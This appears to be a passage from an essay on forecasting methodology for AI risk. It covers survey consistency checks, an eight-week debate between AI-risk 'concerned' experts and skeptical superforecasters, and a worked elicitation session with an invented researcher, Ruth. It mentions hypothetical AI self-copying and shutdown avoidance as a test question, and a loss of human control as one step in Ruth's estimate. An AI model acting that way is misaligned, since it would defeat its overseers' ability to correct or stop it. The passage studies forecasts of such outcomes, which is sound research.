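Deleting contradictory answers removed five of 69 economists, five of 52 AI experts and three of 38 superforecasters from the main results on growth. It also removed 140 of 401 members of the public, whom the team had not asked to revise their answers, so contradictions seem to be common when nobody points them out. The medians barely changed. The economists' overall forecast for 2030 stayed at 2.5%, and their forecast assuming rapid AI progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

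Some of the checks compared participants with one another and had little to do with consistency. One flagged anyone whose forecasts implied that AI would push an outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of participants expected. Another flagged forecasts of economic growth above 30% a year, which would include those of someone who sincerely expected AI to double the economy every two years. An email about such an answer could nudge a dissenter toward the majority view, even with a note that no change is necessary.

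ESPAI's organizers could not have run these checks on their extinction questions, because each respondent saw only one of the three direct versions.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilization could not recover. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists in the field. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

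The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This narrowed the gap between them from 250-fold to about 170-fold, partly for reasons unrelated to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

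Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population.

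The institute traces much of this disagreement to starting assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The skeptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer to agreement. The best question was whether independent testers would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

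Debate also changed few minds in the XPT. One superforecaster who took part wrote that participants had mostly run out of things to say after two weeks, but the discussion went on for nearly three months and was spread too thinly across 59 questions. The same superforecaster said many others saw recent AI progress as another round of hype. An AI expert remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, but conceded that the overall change was small.

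Having too many questions can't be the main reason for the stalemate, because the later project spent eight weeks on AI alone and got nearly the same result. That project's design did make a stalemate more likely, because the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed. People with less settled views might change their estimates more, as the least informed people did at Nate Soares's talk at Harvard. But a panel split between firm estimates of 0.12% and 20% could not honestly agree on the single curve that SHELF requires. The average of the two groups' medians, about 10%, would not represent either group's view.

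### A worked session with an invented expert

An interviewer can still find out how firm each expert's own number is. Ruth, the expert in this example session, and her answers are invented. She is a machine-learning researcher who has read a little about AI risk and has never made a formal forecast. The session takes an afternoon.

The session begins with practice, in which Ruth gives 90% ranges for 20 recent benchmark results that she hasn't seen. Only 12 of her ranges contain the true result. The interviewer shows her the score and advises her to start with a very wide range and narrow it. On the next 20, 17 do. The interviewer leaves lightning strikes and other rare hazards out of the practice because they might lower her later answers about extinction.

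They then agree on a definition of AGI, and Ruth gives the year by which she thinks it is 10% likely (2029), then 90% (2060), then 50% (2035). After half an hour on other topics, the interviewer names years and asks for the probabilities instead. Ruth gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035, 60% by 2045 and 75% by 2060. These answers imply a 50% chance by about 2042, seven years later than her earlier answer of 2035.

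The interviewer draws both curves on one sheet and asks Ruth about the differences. She realizes that when she named years, she ignored the possibility that AGI won't arrive this century. She puts that at 15%, which means the probability of AGI by any year before 2100 can't reach 90%, so she withdraws 2060 as her 90% date. To check the midpoint, the interviewer asks whether AGI by a given year is more or less likely than heads on a coin toss. The question involves no prize, because AGI might change what a prize is worth. Ruth says less likely for 2038 and more likely for 2042, and can't choose for 2040.

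The interviewer next asks Ruth for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Her lowest plausible figure is 0%. Hanea and Nane say that experts often give zero when asked for very small percentages, and they suggest asking in frequencies instead. If that fails, analysts usually replace the zero with a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸. For extinction, that would attribute to the expert a one-in-100-million estimate they never gave. The interviewer asks Ruth to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and say in how many of them AI kills everyone. She says five, so her lowest figure becomes 0.5%. Her highest plausible figure is 10% and her best guess is 3%.

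Later the interviewer asks her to complete "a 1-in-X chance" for the same event, without showing examples, and she writes 1 in 200, which is 0.5%. Then they break the event into steps. For the first step, AGI by 2100, she writes 95%. The interviewer points out that she had just given a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, and she changes her answer to 85%. If AGI does arrive, she gives a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of it, and if they do, a 15% chance that everyone dies by 2100. The product is about 1.3%, and she adds 0.2% for other routes, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus.

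Ruth has now given 3%, 0.5% and 1.5% as the probability of extinction. The interviewer keeps her first two steps fixed and works out that the last step would have to be about 33% for the total to be 3%, or about 4% for it to be 0.5%. Ruth finds 33% too high and 4% too low, but on reflection she raises her estimate for that step from 15% to 20%, which brings the total to 1.9%. Finally, the interviewer describes a jar of 1,000 balls and asks whether drawing an orange one is more likely than extinction. Ruth says no if five balls are orange and yes if 30 are, but she can't choose when the number is between 10 and 20.

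| | First answers | After review |
|---|---|---|
| AGI 50% likely, naming a year | 2035 | 2040 |
| AGI 50% likely, naming probabilities | about 2042 | 2040 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, percentage | 3% | 1–2% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, "1 in X" | 0.5% | 1–2% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, steps | 1.5% | 1.9% |

In a group study, the facilitator would now circulate everyone's answers without names, hold a discussion as in IDEA, and ask for a last private estimate. The report should include the first answers too, because Ruth may have changed some of them to please the interviewer. It should also separate the spread of her answers across formats (0.5% to 3%), which measures how much the wording of the question affected her, from the range she considers plausible (0.5% to 10%), which is her own view of how wrong she might be.

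For a panel, researchers could ask a random half for odds before percentages, publish the median for each format, and count the people whose two answers differ by more than tenfold. If a headline can fit only one number, they should choose its format before they see any answers and print the spread beside it, as in "2% (0.5% to 3% depending on the question)".

The panel's results could then show how much of the disagreement comes from wording. Ruth's first answers differ sixfold, while a 170-fold gap remained between the concerned and skeptical groups. If most real experts were like her, the format could explain only a small part of that gap. Some might be more like the members of the public whose median fell 600,000-fold, and researchers can't identify them by asking each person only once.
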